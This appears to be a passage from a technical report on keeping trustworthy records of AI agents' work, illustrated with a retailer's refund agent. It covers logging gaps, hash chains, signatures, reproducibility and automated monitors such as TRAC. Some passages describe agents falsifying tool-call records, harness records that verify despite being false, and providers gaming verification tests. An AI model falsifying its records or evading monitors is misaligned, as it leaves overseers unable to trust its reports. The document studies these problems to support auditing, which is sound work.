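The paper is inconsistent on M4. In its vendor-by-vendor description, OpenAI has no native monitoring across regions, only a setting that lets eligible customers choose a region for new projects, but the rating that follows counts all four vendors as having the infrastructure. The table uses the vendor-by-vendor description because it identifies the product features.

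M2 applies to models built as a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. A log of which sub-networks ran could help distinguish, say, coding questions from factual ones without anyone reading the text. Such models produce this information internally, but none of the four vendors gives it to customers. Ansari expects vendors could provide it within two to three years if a regulator required it.

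For the refund, an auditor would learn from M1 and M3 that the two model calls used 5,708 tokens, including 310 for reasoning in the second call. M5 would show that the calls came from the retailer's account. M4 would show which region accepted and routed the request, which does not prove where the hardware was. These records would be the same if the agent had proposed a refund of 240 euros.

The text is in request logs, which depend on settings that a retailer may have chosen for other reasons. On Vertex AI, customers can log requests to other companies' models only if they use a regional server address rather than Google's global one. These logs go into a database table that the customer owns. Google always logs administrative changes, but customers have to enable logs of data access.

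Ansari rates M1, M3, M4 and M5 as "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. An outside auditor still needs someone's cooperation to get the records. The definition of M5 includes log access for regulators or auditors, but most of the features Ansari cites as evidence are security certificates, retention periods and logs for the customer's own administrators. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating.

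### Identifying the person who reviewed an output

Account information usually identifies the organisation but not the individual user. The start-up in *Engaged AI Governance* met this limit in its own application. The company has about ten people in development and related roles and makes software that supports training and work in industrial settings. Two developers installed the tracing tool Langfuse on the company's own cloud infrastructure in about 32 person-hours over two working days. A configuration problem delayed them on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a longer delay would have threatened a delivery to a customer.

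That effort gave the company traces of its AI workflows in development, testing and live use. The traces identify the customer organisation but not the individual human overseer, so an investigator would have to ask the customer who had checked a result.

The paper compares this gap with Article 12(3)(d) of the AI Act, which requires logs to identify the people who verified results in certain high-risk systems. The company's products are not high-risk, so the missing names did not breach this requirement. Its experience suggests that a small team can set up tracing for model calls in days, but recording who reviewed the results may take longer because of the login and privacy problems described earlier. One of the paper's authors was the company's AI governance officer, which explains the detailed access but means the account is not independent.

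The retailer could avoid part of this problem by passing the supervisor's staff number from the approval screen to the trace. A coded identifier would be enough for most audits if the retailer separately kept a list linking codes to names.

### Personal accounts and unregistered tools

Some AI use bypasses the points where the deployer records activity. Rao and colleagues report that employees with access to an approved AI tool may still use personal accounts for some questions. One workshop participant said it was difficult not to know who uses which systems, including on personal devices.

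Suppose a supervisor copies a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her own phone, asks whether a 25 percent deduction is fair, and then approves 180 euros on the retailer's screen. The chatbot's provider may have a record of the conversation under her personal account, but nothing that connects it to the refund. The retailer has a record of the approval, but no sign that another AI system influenced it. Blocking chatbot websites on work computers would not stop her from using one on her phone.

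Developers can create a similar gap. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers who call model providers directly with personal or team keys, and prototypes that become part of a live product before anyone reviews them. If a retailer's engineer adds a model to the returns page this way, the calls may bypass the gateway, and the security team may not know the system exists. The paper proposes a framework and does not measure how often this happens.

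To find unregistered AI systems, Bandara and colleagues would scan records in LangSmith and Datadog, two products that collect traces, and compare them with the company's list of approved systems. This should catch a system that a team has instrumented but forgotten to register. It would miss a script that sends no traces to either product. Expense claims and network records of connections to model providers could reveal some of these scripts, but the company would have neither kind of record for an employee who uses a free account on a private phone.

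### Self-hosted models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. If the retailer did this, its engineers could record more than a commercial provider's customer can, including the raw reasoning and the exact model file. Outsiders would have fewer records, because no provider would hold a second copy of the calls. An auditor would depend on the retailer's logs and whatever the tool servers recorded.

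Ansari finds that a model on a private machine with no network supervisor has no shared monitoring. Decentralised networks can split a single request among machines in several places, so that no one operator holds the complete record. The paper suggests hardware controls as the fallback. These might help a government find large computing clusters, but an auditor could not use them to learn what an agent said about opened packaging.

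This also limits the vendor table above. Ansari rates all six monitoring mechanisms inadequate against a state-level actor that deploys models on its own infrastructure, because they record activity on commercial platforms, which such an actor can avoid. An ordinary company can run a small open-weight model with far fewer resources than a state has, so routine audits can also lack a provider's record.

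### Agents and outputs that cross company boundaries

A refund may also depend on another company's agent. Suppose the retailer's agent asks a courier's agent whether the parcel came back, and the courier's agent says yes. The retailer can log the question and the reply. The courier's log may show that its agent answered from an old status page and never checked the depot's scanner. An investigator needs both logs and an identifier that appears in both to match their records of the exchange.

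Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature, and workshop participants asked how to use them to track unexpected behaviour. Watermarks in AI-generated text are a poor substitute because users can easily remove them. The number of companies involved can also grow quickly, as in the AI services Bandara and colleagues describe, where a single user request passes through five vendors.

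Providers and deployers each have a limited view of what the other does. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, providers depend on deployers to tell them how a model is used. If the model proposes 180 euros and the retailer's software converts the amount into the wrong currency, the provider's record will look correct. In the other direction, participants in the NIST workshops said they could not see what third-party applications would do with their data.

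Contracts can fill some of these gaps. The retailer could require the courier to keep an exchange identifier and to release the matching record in a dispute. It could also send the provider a sample of final outcomes, so the provider learns when a plausible output led to a wrong payment. Neither step helps if the other company's software never recorded the relevant event.

### Missing entries in Microsoft's logs

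An official log can lack an entry the customer expects, even when it is kept in the right place. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents, normally creates an audit entry when it reads a file for a user. In July 2025 a security researcher found that under some conditions it could summarise a file without creating the expected entry. The researcher describes the fault in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. heise online's news report *AI assistant* describes the same fault and names the researcher as Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software start-up.

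Korman found the problem while testing a product feature that relied on the log. By his account, he reported it to Microsoft on 4 July, and Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Microsoft rated the problem "important" but did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a security vulnerability. It also told him it had no plans to notify customers. He later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

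Because of that decision, a company looking into a leak from June 2025 could search its audit log, find no Copilot access to a file and wrongly rule Copilot out. Pistachio argues that any organisation that used Copilot before the fix may have an incomplete log, which is plausible because the fault could occur by accident. Nobody has published a count of missing entries, so the size of the gap is unknown.

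A second case involved Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), from the monitoring vendor Datadog's Security Labs, describes a test in which researchers changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events that it should contain. Four types of administrative event were missing, including changes to how users log in and to whether the agent records conversations. Someone could therefore turn off conversation recording without the change appearing in the log.

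Microsoft fixed all four types by October 2025, and Datadog confirmed the fix. When Datadog tested again in November, two types no longer appeared reliably. The problem remained when Datadog published its findings in March 2026, although Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce it. Passing one test therefore does not show that a log will stay complete after later software changes.

The retailer can copy Datadog's method by running scripted refunds and checking that each one appears in every log. If a log randomly loses 5 percent of entries, a test of 60 refunds has about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one loss (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). The Copilot fault depended on particular conditions, though, so the test also needs varied requests, because 60 copies of the same refund could all be logged correctly even if such a fault existed.

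### Tesla's crash data

Car crash data is an older example of a record that often failed to reach the company relying on it. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in April 2024, it found that Tesla did not know about every crash involving the system, or even every severe one. A car could send its data only if it had a mobile connection and its antenna survived. Tesla received data mostly for crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device.

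To judge the size of the gap, NHTSA used national crash statistics for 2021, in which only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involved an airbag deployment. A system triggered mainly by airbags will therefore miss most crashes that the police record, and those it captures will tend to be the more violent ones. The 18 percent figure covers all makes of car, so it does not measure the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla missed.

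NHTSA's reporting rules come from a standing order it first issued in 2021. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives a company five days to report a qualifying crash after receiving notice of it. For driver-assistance systems like Autopilot, a crash qualifies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. Notice can come from a customer, a lawsuit or a news report as well as from the car. Crashes the company never learns about go unreported.

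### How much of the refund agent's work has a complete record?

Gaps at different capture points add up. Suppose that 95 percent of the retailer's 1,000,000 monthly interactions pass through the gateway, that 90 percent of those have text capture switched on, and that software can join 97 percent of the remainder to the tool's record. If every interaction uses at least one tool, the share with a complete record is

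0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.829, or about 83 percent.

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Interactions remaining | Interactions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | | 1,000,000 | |
| Pass through the gateway | 95% | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Have text capture on | 90% | 855,000 | 95,000 |
| Join to the tool's record | 97% | 829,350 | 25,650 |

About 171,000 interactions a month therefore lack a complete record, although each stage appears to work well. Switching on text capture everywhere would raise the share of interactions with a complete record to about 92 percent. Sending every interaction through the gateway would raise it to 87 percent, and fixing every failed join to about 86 percent. On these numbers, the retailer should start with text capture, unless it is off because of privacy rules.

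The percentages can be multiplied because each applies to the interactions left from the stage before. If three departments instead reported 95, 90 and 97 percent of all interactions, the complete share could range from 82 percent, if the gaps never overlapped, to 90 percent, if the smaller gaps fell entirely within the largest.

The 95 percent is the hardest figure to establish because the gateway has no record of traffic that bypasses it, so the retailer needs a count from another source. The provider's token bill can show extra calls on the retailer's account, but not calls on personal accounts. The application can count conversations, and the payment service can count refunds.

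These counts also show whether records are missing more often for the interactions that matter most, which affects any estimate an auditor makes from the remaining records. Suppose that in one month the payment service lists 20,000 refunds above 150 euros, the ones that require a supervisor's approval, and the retailer has complete records for 14,000 of them. Coverage for these refunds is then 70 percent, compared with 83 percent for the agent as a whole.

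## How is a record fixed so that it can be trusted later?

An auditor who receives complete records for 14,000 large refunds still needs to know whether anyone has changed them since they were written. The retailer wrote and stores the records, and it has a motive to alter the ones that show careless approvals. Engineers have standard methods for detecting later changes, some of them decades older than language models, and recent proposals for AI agents mostly combine these methods.

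### From an event to a hash

Software first gives each event a unique identifier. If a log lists two refunds of 180 euros to the same customer on the same day, the identifiers show whether they are two payments or one payment logged twice. Software can also give each entry a sequence number that rises by one, so a jump from 4,101 to 4,103 shows that an entry has been lost.

When an investigator combines logs from several systems, the apparent order of events depends on the systems' clocks. In the refund trace, the payment began 7.60 seconds after the customer's request. Suppose the supervisor clicked "approve" at 7.50 seconds, but the approval application's clock was one second fast. The application would record the click at 8.50 seconds, and the payment would appear to have started before anyone approved it. Companies limit this problem by regularly setting their servers to a common time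 source. If they also log the size of each correction, an investigator can judge how far to trust the recorded order of two close events.

Next, the software has to write the event as text in exactly one way. `{"amount":180,"currency":"EUR"}` and `{"currency":"EUR","amount":180.0}` mean the same thing, but they are different strings, so they would produce different hashes. A canonical encoding fixes the order of the fields, the number format and the spacing. Without one, a later check could report tampering when a program had only rearranged the fields.

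A hash function turns the text into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes whether the input is one click or a long transcript. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who holds only the hash can later confirm that a text is the original.

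### A three-entry hash chain

Separate hashes for each entry do not reveal that someone has deleted an entry or swapped two of them. A hash chain does, because each new hash also covers the one before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for holding agents to signed permissions, uses a rule of this form:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ∥ r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and ∥ joins two texts end to end. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, also includes the sequence number in each hash.

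SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 100. Supervisor 27 approved the refund, and someone later changes that staff number to 45.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes 180 euros | 280 | 280 |
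| 2 | Supervisor 27 approves | 707 | 725 |
| 3 | Payment service sends 180 euros | 097 | 655 |

The original hash of entry 2 is 707, the last three digits of 31 × 280 + 27 = 8,707. If the editor changes only the staff number, from 27 to the supervisor's 45, the sum becomes 8,725. A checking program then computes 725, finds 707 in the log and reports entry 2. If the editor also replaces 707 with 725, the program reports entry 3, because that entry's hash should now be 655 and the log has 097.

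An editor with full access can replace 097 as well, and then the whole log passes the check. Deleting entries from the end also goes undetected, because entries 1 and 2 still pass the check without entry 3. Either change can be detected only if someone else already holds the last hash, 097. aiAuthZ therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

The toy function would also give 707 for staff number 1027, so an editor could substitute that number without breaking the chain. SHA-256 is designed to avoid this weakness.

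### Signatures and outside storage

A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly these bytes. If the harness holds the private key, an intruder who takes over the harness can rewrite the chain and sign it again. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces a partial defence to Schneier and Kelsey. In their method, the machine changes its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder cannot forge entries written before the break-in.

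An outside timestamping service can date a record. The retailer sends the service a hash of the record, and the service returns the hash and the current time, signed together. This proves that the record existed by that time, but it doesn't prove when the recorded event happened, or that it happened at all.

Who keeps the log matters more than which technology it uses. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log under the operator's control may show tampering, but auditors still have to trust the operator. A simple remedy would be for the retailer to email the last hash of each day to its external auditor. The hash is 32 bytes long and contains no customer data. The auditor could then detect any later change to that day's entries, but not a change made before the email was sent.

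A company can hash its records and still delete conversations. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers a hash of each payload, so the chain still verifies after the operator erases the payload.

### Merkle trees

To check one refund against a long chain, an auditor has to recompute every later link up to the last hash. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. Software hashes each event, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With four events, the root is

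H(H(h₁ ∥ h₂) ∥ H(h₃ ∥ h₄)).

To prove that event 2 is in the tree, the retailer gives the auditor the event, the hash h₁ and the combined hash of events 3 and 4. The auditor hashes event 2, combines that hash with h₁, combines the result with the hash of events 3 and 4, and compares the outcome with the root. The two neighbouring hashes that the retailer supplies are called an inclusion proof.

The proof contains one 32-byte hash for each level of the tree. A tree of 1,000,000 events has 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof is 640 bytes. A list of all the event hashes would be 32 megabytes. The retailer has a million interactions a month. At six events per interaction, the tree has 23 levels and a proof is 736 bytes. Because the proof contains only hashes, the auditor sees none of the other customers' messages.

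A related method, the consistency proof, shows that a larger tree still contains everything in an earlier one. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. *Right to History* (2026) proposes the same structure for agents' actions and cites Crosby and Wallach's result that a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. An inclusion proof shows only that a given event is in the log, so it cannot show that the agent made no other refunds.

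### What else must stay fixed

An unaltered record can become unreadable if the things it refers to have changed. The retailer needs to fix at least five of them:

| Item | A change that would mislead an auditor | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider moves the name "model-x" to a newer model | The version that answered |
| System prompt | An engineer adds "round up in the customer's favour" | The full text and its hash |
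| Tool versions | The order lookup starts returning prices without tax | The version of each tool and its input format |
| Policy documents | The deduction falls from 25 to 20 percent | The document the agent read and its hash |
| Schema version | The field `amount` switches from euros to cents | A version number in each record |

A hash of the policy is useless unless the retailer also keeps the policy. With both, an auditor can check that the policy they receive is the one the agent read, then use it to determine whether the correct refund was 180 or 192 euros. Recording the schema version prevents cruder mistakes, such as reading 18000 cents as 18,000 euros.

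The model version is harder to fix in a record because a commercial provider controls it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a model name refers to a configuration that includes weights, system prompts, safety filters, hardware and serving software. The provider can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and withdrew it within four days, all under the same name.

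Ristea and Mavroudis also tested `system_fingerprint`, an identifier that OpenAI returns with some responses and that is supposed to identify the configuration behind a request. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 responses across six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8 percent of any name's responses. Even gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated name of the kind researchers treat as fixed, produced 129.

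The model's behaviour may have changed less often than these counts suggest, because OpenAI does not publish what the fingerprint covers, and a different server might be enough to alter it. Two of the dated GPT-4o versions shared no fingerprints with any other name in the survey, so the field probably carries some information about which version answered. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer interface omits it. The retailer should store such identifiers when they are available, but an auditor should not treat a matching model name as proof of an identical system.

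### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

If an auditor doubts a record and sends the logged prompt to the model again, the answer may differ even if nothing on the retailer's side has changed.

Part of the variation in output is deliberate, because software usually picks each token at random, using probabilities the model assigns. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable token each time, and a fixed random seed makes the random choices repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not control the remaining variation, which comes from the way servers do arithmetic.

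Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down. Adding the small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and graphics processors use an order of addition that suits the size of the batch. The retailer's request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the provider is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model produces.

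In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then repeated them under normal batching. Among the 80 requests they plot, the two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. Once one token differed, most outputs diverged almost immediately, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. A rerun of the refund might therefore give the same amount with a different explanation, or a different amount if the model had assigned two amounts nearly equal probability.

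In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a way to remove this effect by using the same order of addition for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company obtained 1,000 identical runs from the model Qwen3-8B. Two programs for running language models on servers, vLLM and SGLang, support this method, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026).

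Making output reproducible can slow a server considerably. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handled 11 ordinary requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the speed fell by 56 percent for all of them. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the server returns to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and only requests for reproducible output cause extra work. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, so the ordinary order of addition stays the same.

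*Vosti* (2026) notes that a server's scheduler and its stored results from earlier tokens also affect the calculation, so a provider has to control the whole system, not just the arithmetic. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues thought reproducible inference was still largely confined to debugging and verification. A retailer that uses a commercial provider can't use reproducible inference unless the provider offers it.

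Without reproducible inference, reruns can still show what a model tends to do. The auditor should supply the stored order and policy text and disconnect the live tools, because the test might otherwise send the customer another 180 euros. Suppose the record shows a proposal of 240 euros, but the model proposes 180 euros in all 100 reruns. A model that proposes 240 euros in 3 percent of runs would produce this result about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The reruns would make the logged proposal look unusual but would not prove that someone had altered it.

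### Checking which model answered

The trace lists "model-x-2026-08-14" as the model that answered because the provider's response contained that name. Outsiders have some ways to test such claims, such as comparing models by their one-token answers to simple prompts, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does. The paper cites research by Gao and colleagues on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, 11 of which produced outputs that were statistically incompatible with the original model. Customers of those 11 services did not get what the name suggested, though this does not establish fraud, since a service may have compressed the model to save money.

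*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which a service sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures the probability that model assigns to the text the service returned. Honest services choose their own temperature settings and default prompts, often without documenting them, so an auditor who compares a service with only one reference setup could mistake those choices for a substituted model. The method also requires the model's weights, so the auditor cannot use it on a closed model.

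These tests describe a service as a whole. If a provider sends 5 percent of requests to a substitute model, a good test may detect the substitution, but it cannot show which model handled the disputed refund. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider could tune its system to pass the tests if it recognises the prompts.

Remote attestation could provide evidence about a single response. The provider runs the model in a protected part of a processor, and the hardware signs a report that ties each output to particular weights and software. Any change to the configuration would change the report. This needs the provider's cooperation, and Ristea and Mavroudis say that the key management it would require at commercial scale does not yet exist for AI systems. Attestation would also fail if the provider controlled the whole process.

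### An audit trail across a model's life

A refund record can show which model answered, but not why the retailer chose that model or who approved its release. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one chronological record that covers training data, model selection, testing, deployment and later incidents.

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters record technical events, such as the end of a training run or a changed prompt template. People use a separate tool to record decisions, which can be approvals, waivers of normal controls, or formal statements about something such as a licence. The storage layer puts all of these into one append-only hash chain. In the use layer, an auditor checks the chain, selects the events for one model or deployment, and compares versions.

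Every event has a core set of fields, including an event identifier, a timestamp, the person or program that acted, the event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Each event also contains its own hash, the previous event's hash and, optionally, a signature. An industry could add its own rules, for instance that an approval must appear before any deployment.

In one of their scenarios, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. Months later, investigators could find the version that was live, its prompt template, its test results, who approved the release, and any conditions on that approval. They would still have to interview staff and read other logs to learn why this customer received bad advice, because the trail records the order of events but not their causes.

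The team built part of the design as an open-source Python library that developers can connect to a common training tool with a few lines of code. For live use, it records the response time, hashes of requests and responses and, if the operator wants it, a short preview. At the retailer, the hashes could confirm that a conversation saved elsewhere is genuine, but they could not restore a lost one. The built-in approval events cover only datasets, model versions and releases, so the retailer would have to add its own event for the supervisor's click.

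Replaying the library's plain hash chain does not confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, though Ojewale and colleagues say it does. Someone with write access could remove the last entries, or rewrite the file from its fixed starting value, and the check would still pass. The full design includes signatures and outside timestamping, which would help. A retailer that adopts the library should add at least an external copy of the latest hash.

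### Agentic Process Evidence

*Agentic process evidence* (October 2026) covers a shorter period in more detail. Two employees of the software vendor JFrog designed it mainly for coding agents, whose work ends in a commit, a saved set of changes to source code. A commit records its author and what changed, but not the model, tools or agent sessions behind the change.

The design links them in four steps:

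1. While the agent works, a collector records each session, including prompts, replies, tool calls and any reasoning text the harness has.
2. The collector uploads the session logs to a registry that stores each one under its hash.
3. When someone makes the commit, the collector signs a statement that names the commit and cites every session log by location and hash.
4. Before the code goes into use, a separate program called a gate checks the signature, the commit and every cited log. If anything is missing or does not match, the gate blocks the release.

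The statement must also name an accountable owner. It can list the models, the tools, the human reviewers, and the policies the agent received, each with a hash. If a tool later turns out to be compromised, an investigator can search the registry for every session that used it and then find the affected commits.

Small settings can defeat the gate. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, a required check that reports "skipped" counts as passed, so the evidence check has to report a failure when the evidence is missing.

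The design also covers customer support, where there is no commit, so the statement refers to the session log or the support case. In the example, a customer asks for a refund after 20 days, and the agent refuses because the policy allows 14. The statement contains the order number and a hash of the refund policy. A second statement, from an automated policy checker, marks the session as aligned with the policy. But the example log includes the agent's request for the order and not the result, so the only evidence for the 20 days is the customer's own message. The accountable owner is a team address, and a human reviewer is optional. The retailer would have to require both the tool results and the supervisor's name.

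This design comes from a vendor, JFrog, which does not report it in operation. The examples are illustrations, so there is no evidence yet of how often the collector misses a session or how many legitimate releases the gate blocks.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a payload since it was signed, but not that the payload is complete or true. The JFrog design comes with this caveat, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but that can apply only to actions that passed through its own checkpoint.

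*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a signed log cannot by itself show that nothing was left out. The argument also applies to refunds. Suppose that the agent makes two refunds in a month, both with approval. Now suppose instead that it also makes a third without approval, which the harness leaves out of its log. The signed log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same conclusion, even though "Every refund had approval" is true only in the first case. Stronger signatures cannot help, because the missing refund was never in the data that the harness signed.

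Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can verify even when the record is false. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Signing the tool-call records that agents falsified in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 would likewise have protected the false versions from later changes.

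Records can also omit things by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, its saved records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework. A language model did most of that examination, and a second model reached the same result for 15 of the 16.

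A second record, kept outside the harness, can expose such gaps. Dai and colleagues logged the messages between harness and model separately and compared the two records in both directions. On one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The runs were short coding tasks in a controlled environment. A busy retailer with several suppliers would probably have more mismatches to explain.

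For refunds, the retailer's bank already keeps a suitable second record, because it logs every transfer and the harness cannot edit the bank's log. If the bank lists 20,000 transfers and the signed harness log lists 19,940 refunds, the auditor knows that at least 60 transfers need an explanation.

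## What do automated monitors make of the record?

The bank's list shows the auditor that at least 60 transfers need an explanation, but not whether the other 19,940 refunds were correct. To find out, someone has to read the records. Reading the retailer's 1,000,000 monthly interactions at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. Most organisations therefore have programs read everything and people read only what the programs select. Regulators and the public usually receive even less, such as a percentage or a quarterly total.

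### How monitors produce alerts

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules. A program can raise an alert whenever a refund exceeds 150 euros and the log contains no approval. The same record always gives the same result, and an auditor can read the rule. Blocklists, which search for listed words or addresses, work similarly. So does hash-matching, which compares a file's hash with those of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists both among the company's detection tools, along with classifiers and reasoning models. A fixed rule works only if the record contains the field it checks, and a blocklist can't determine whether the agent misled a customer about opened packaging.

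A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. It gives each new message or conversation a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that when its systems failed to block content they should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI was adjusting its thresholds in response.

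A better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* describes a tool from November 2026 that detects images of child sexual abuse, including images nobody has catalogued. OpenAI reports that in early tests the tool flagged 48 percent fewer images and found the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be abusive (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

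A language model can also judge a transcript by answering a plain-language question from the operator, such as "Did the agent describe the refund policy correctly?" It needs no labelled examples and can give reasons for its answer. It costs more per transcript than a fixed rule and may answer differently on a second run. Some judges also read the monitored model's reasoning where the operator holds it, though OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable.

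An operator can turn the alerts from any of these monitors into a rate by dividing the number of flagged conversations by the total. Providers that want only trends can also use privacy-preserving clustering, which groups conversations by topic.

### A temporal rule on the refund trace

Some faults appear only in the order of events. A log may contain both an approval and a payment, but the payment may have come first. The method of Alamdari and colleagues, which checks labelled events against a formal rule, can catch this. They call their algorithms TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance, and write the rules in Linear Temporal Logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "No payment before approval" becomes

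¬pay U approve

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until".

After each event, TRAC rewrites the rule as whatever must still hold for the rest of the trace. For this rule, the rewritten version is

approve ∨ (¬pay ∧ rule)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and the program fills in true or false for the current step. If the step contains neither an approval nor a payment, the rule stays as it was. An approval makes it true, and a payment without an approval makes it false.

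| Event in the refund | Label | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, two lookups, proposal | None | ¬pay U approve | Undecided |
| Supervisor clicks "approve" | approve | True | Satisfied |
| Payment service sends 180 euros | pay | True | Satisfied |
| *If the log has no click:* payment straight after the proposal | pay | False | Violated |

The last row shows what the retailer would get from a default OpenTelemetry trace, which has no entry for the approval. TRAC would report a violation even though a supervisor approved the refund. A one-second clock error that placed the click after the payment would cause the same false report. The rule also cannot detect when a supervisor clicks without reading, because the label "approve" is true either way.

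The basic algorithm stops at its first verdict. Once a supervisor has approved one refund, the rule is satisfied for good, and a second payment of 180 euros in the same conversation would pass. A variant, TRAC with Reset, returns to the original rule after every verdict. With the rule above, this would create a false alarm on every proper refund: the approval would complete the rule, the program would start again, and the payment would then look unapproved. The retailer would need a rule that ends with the payment:

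¬pay U (approve ∧ ○◇pay)

Here ○ means "from the next step" and ◇ means "eventually". The rule is now complete only when a payment follows the approval. The program then resets, and a second payment without a new approval counts as a violation.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always correct if the labels are perfect. In rare cases, TRAC leaves a rule undecided even though the events have already settled it. Each verdict comes with a witness, which lists the steps at which the rule changed and their inputs and outputs. An auditor can use the witness to check an alert without rereading the whole log.

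### How TRAC compared with language-model judges

Alamdari and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments: a logistics problem with 20 packages to deliver by truck, a text game about cooking, and a set of elementary science tasks. Language-model agents received a task and a list of rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1, and sometimes broke the rules. Each auditing method had to find every violation in the logs.

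The study scored the methods over 40 runs with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. TRAC with a language model as its labeller had the highest scores. Even with a small labeller, it did better than the largest models used as judges on their own. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was probably following the order of events.

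The correct answers in this test came from running TRAC itself with perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only when its labeller made a mistake. This method is reasonable for rules with an exact meaning, but it does not show whether a formula expresses what a company intended.

All six labellers were less accurate in the truck problem (77 to 79 percent of facts correct) than in the cooking game (87 to 99 percent) or the science tasks (98 or 99 percent). A larger model barely helped with the trucks. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest, was right 77 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 78 percent of the time. If a verdict depends on two labels that are each right 78 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be right only 61 percent of the time. The retailer can avoid this problem for approvals and payments, because the harness can log both as named events that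 ordinary code can label. It would still need a language model for a rule such as "warn the customer about the deduction before proposing an amount".

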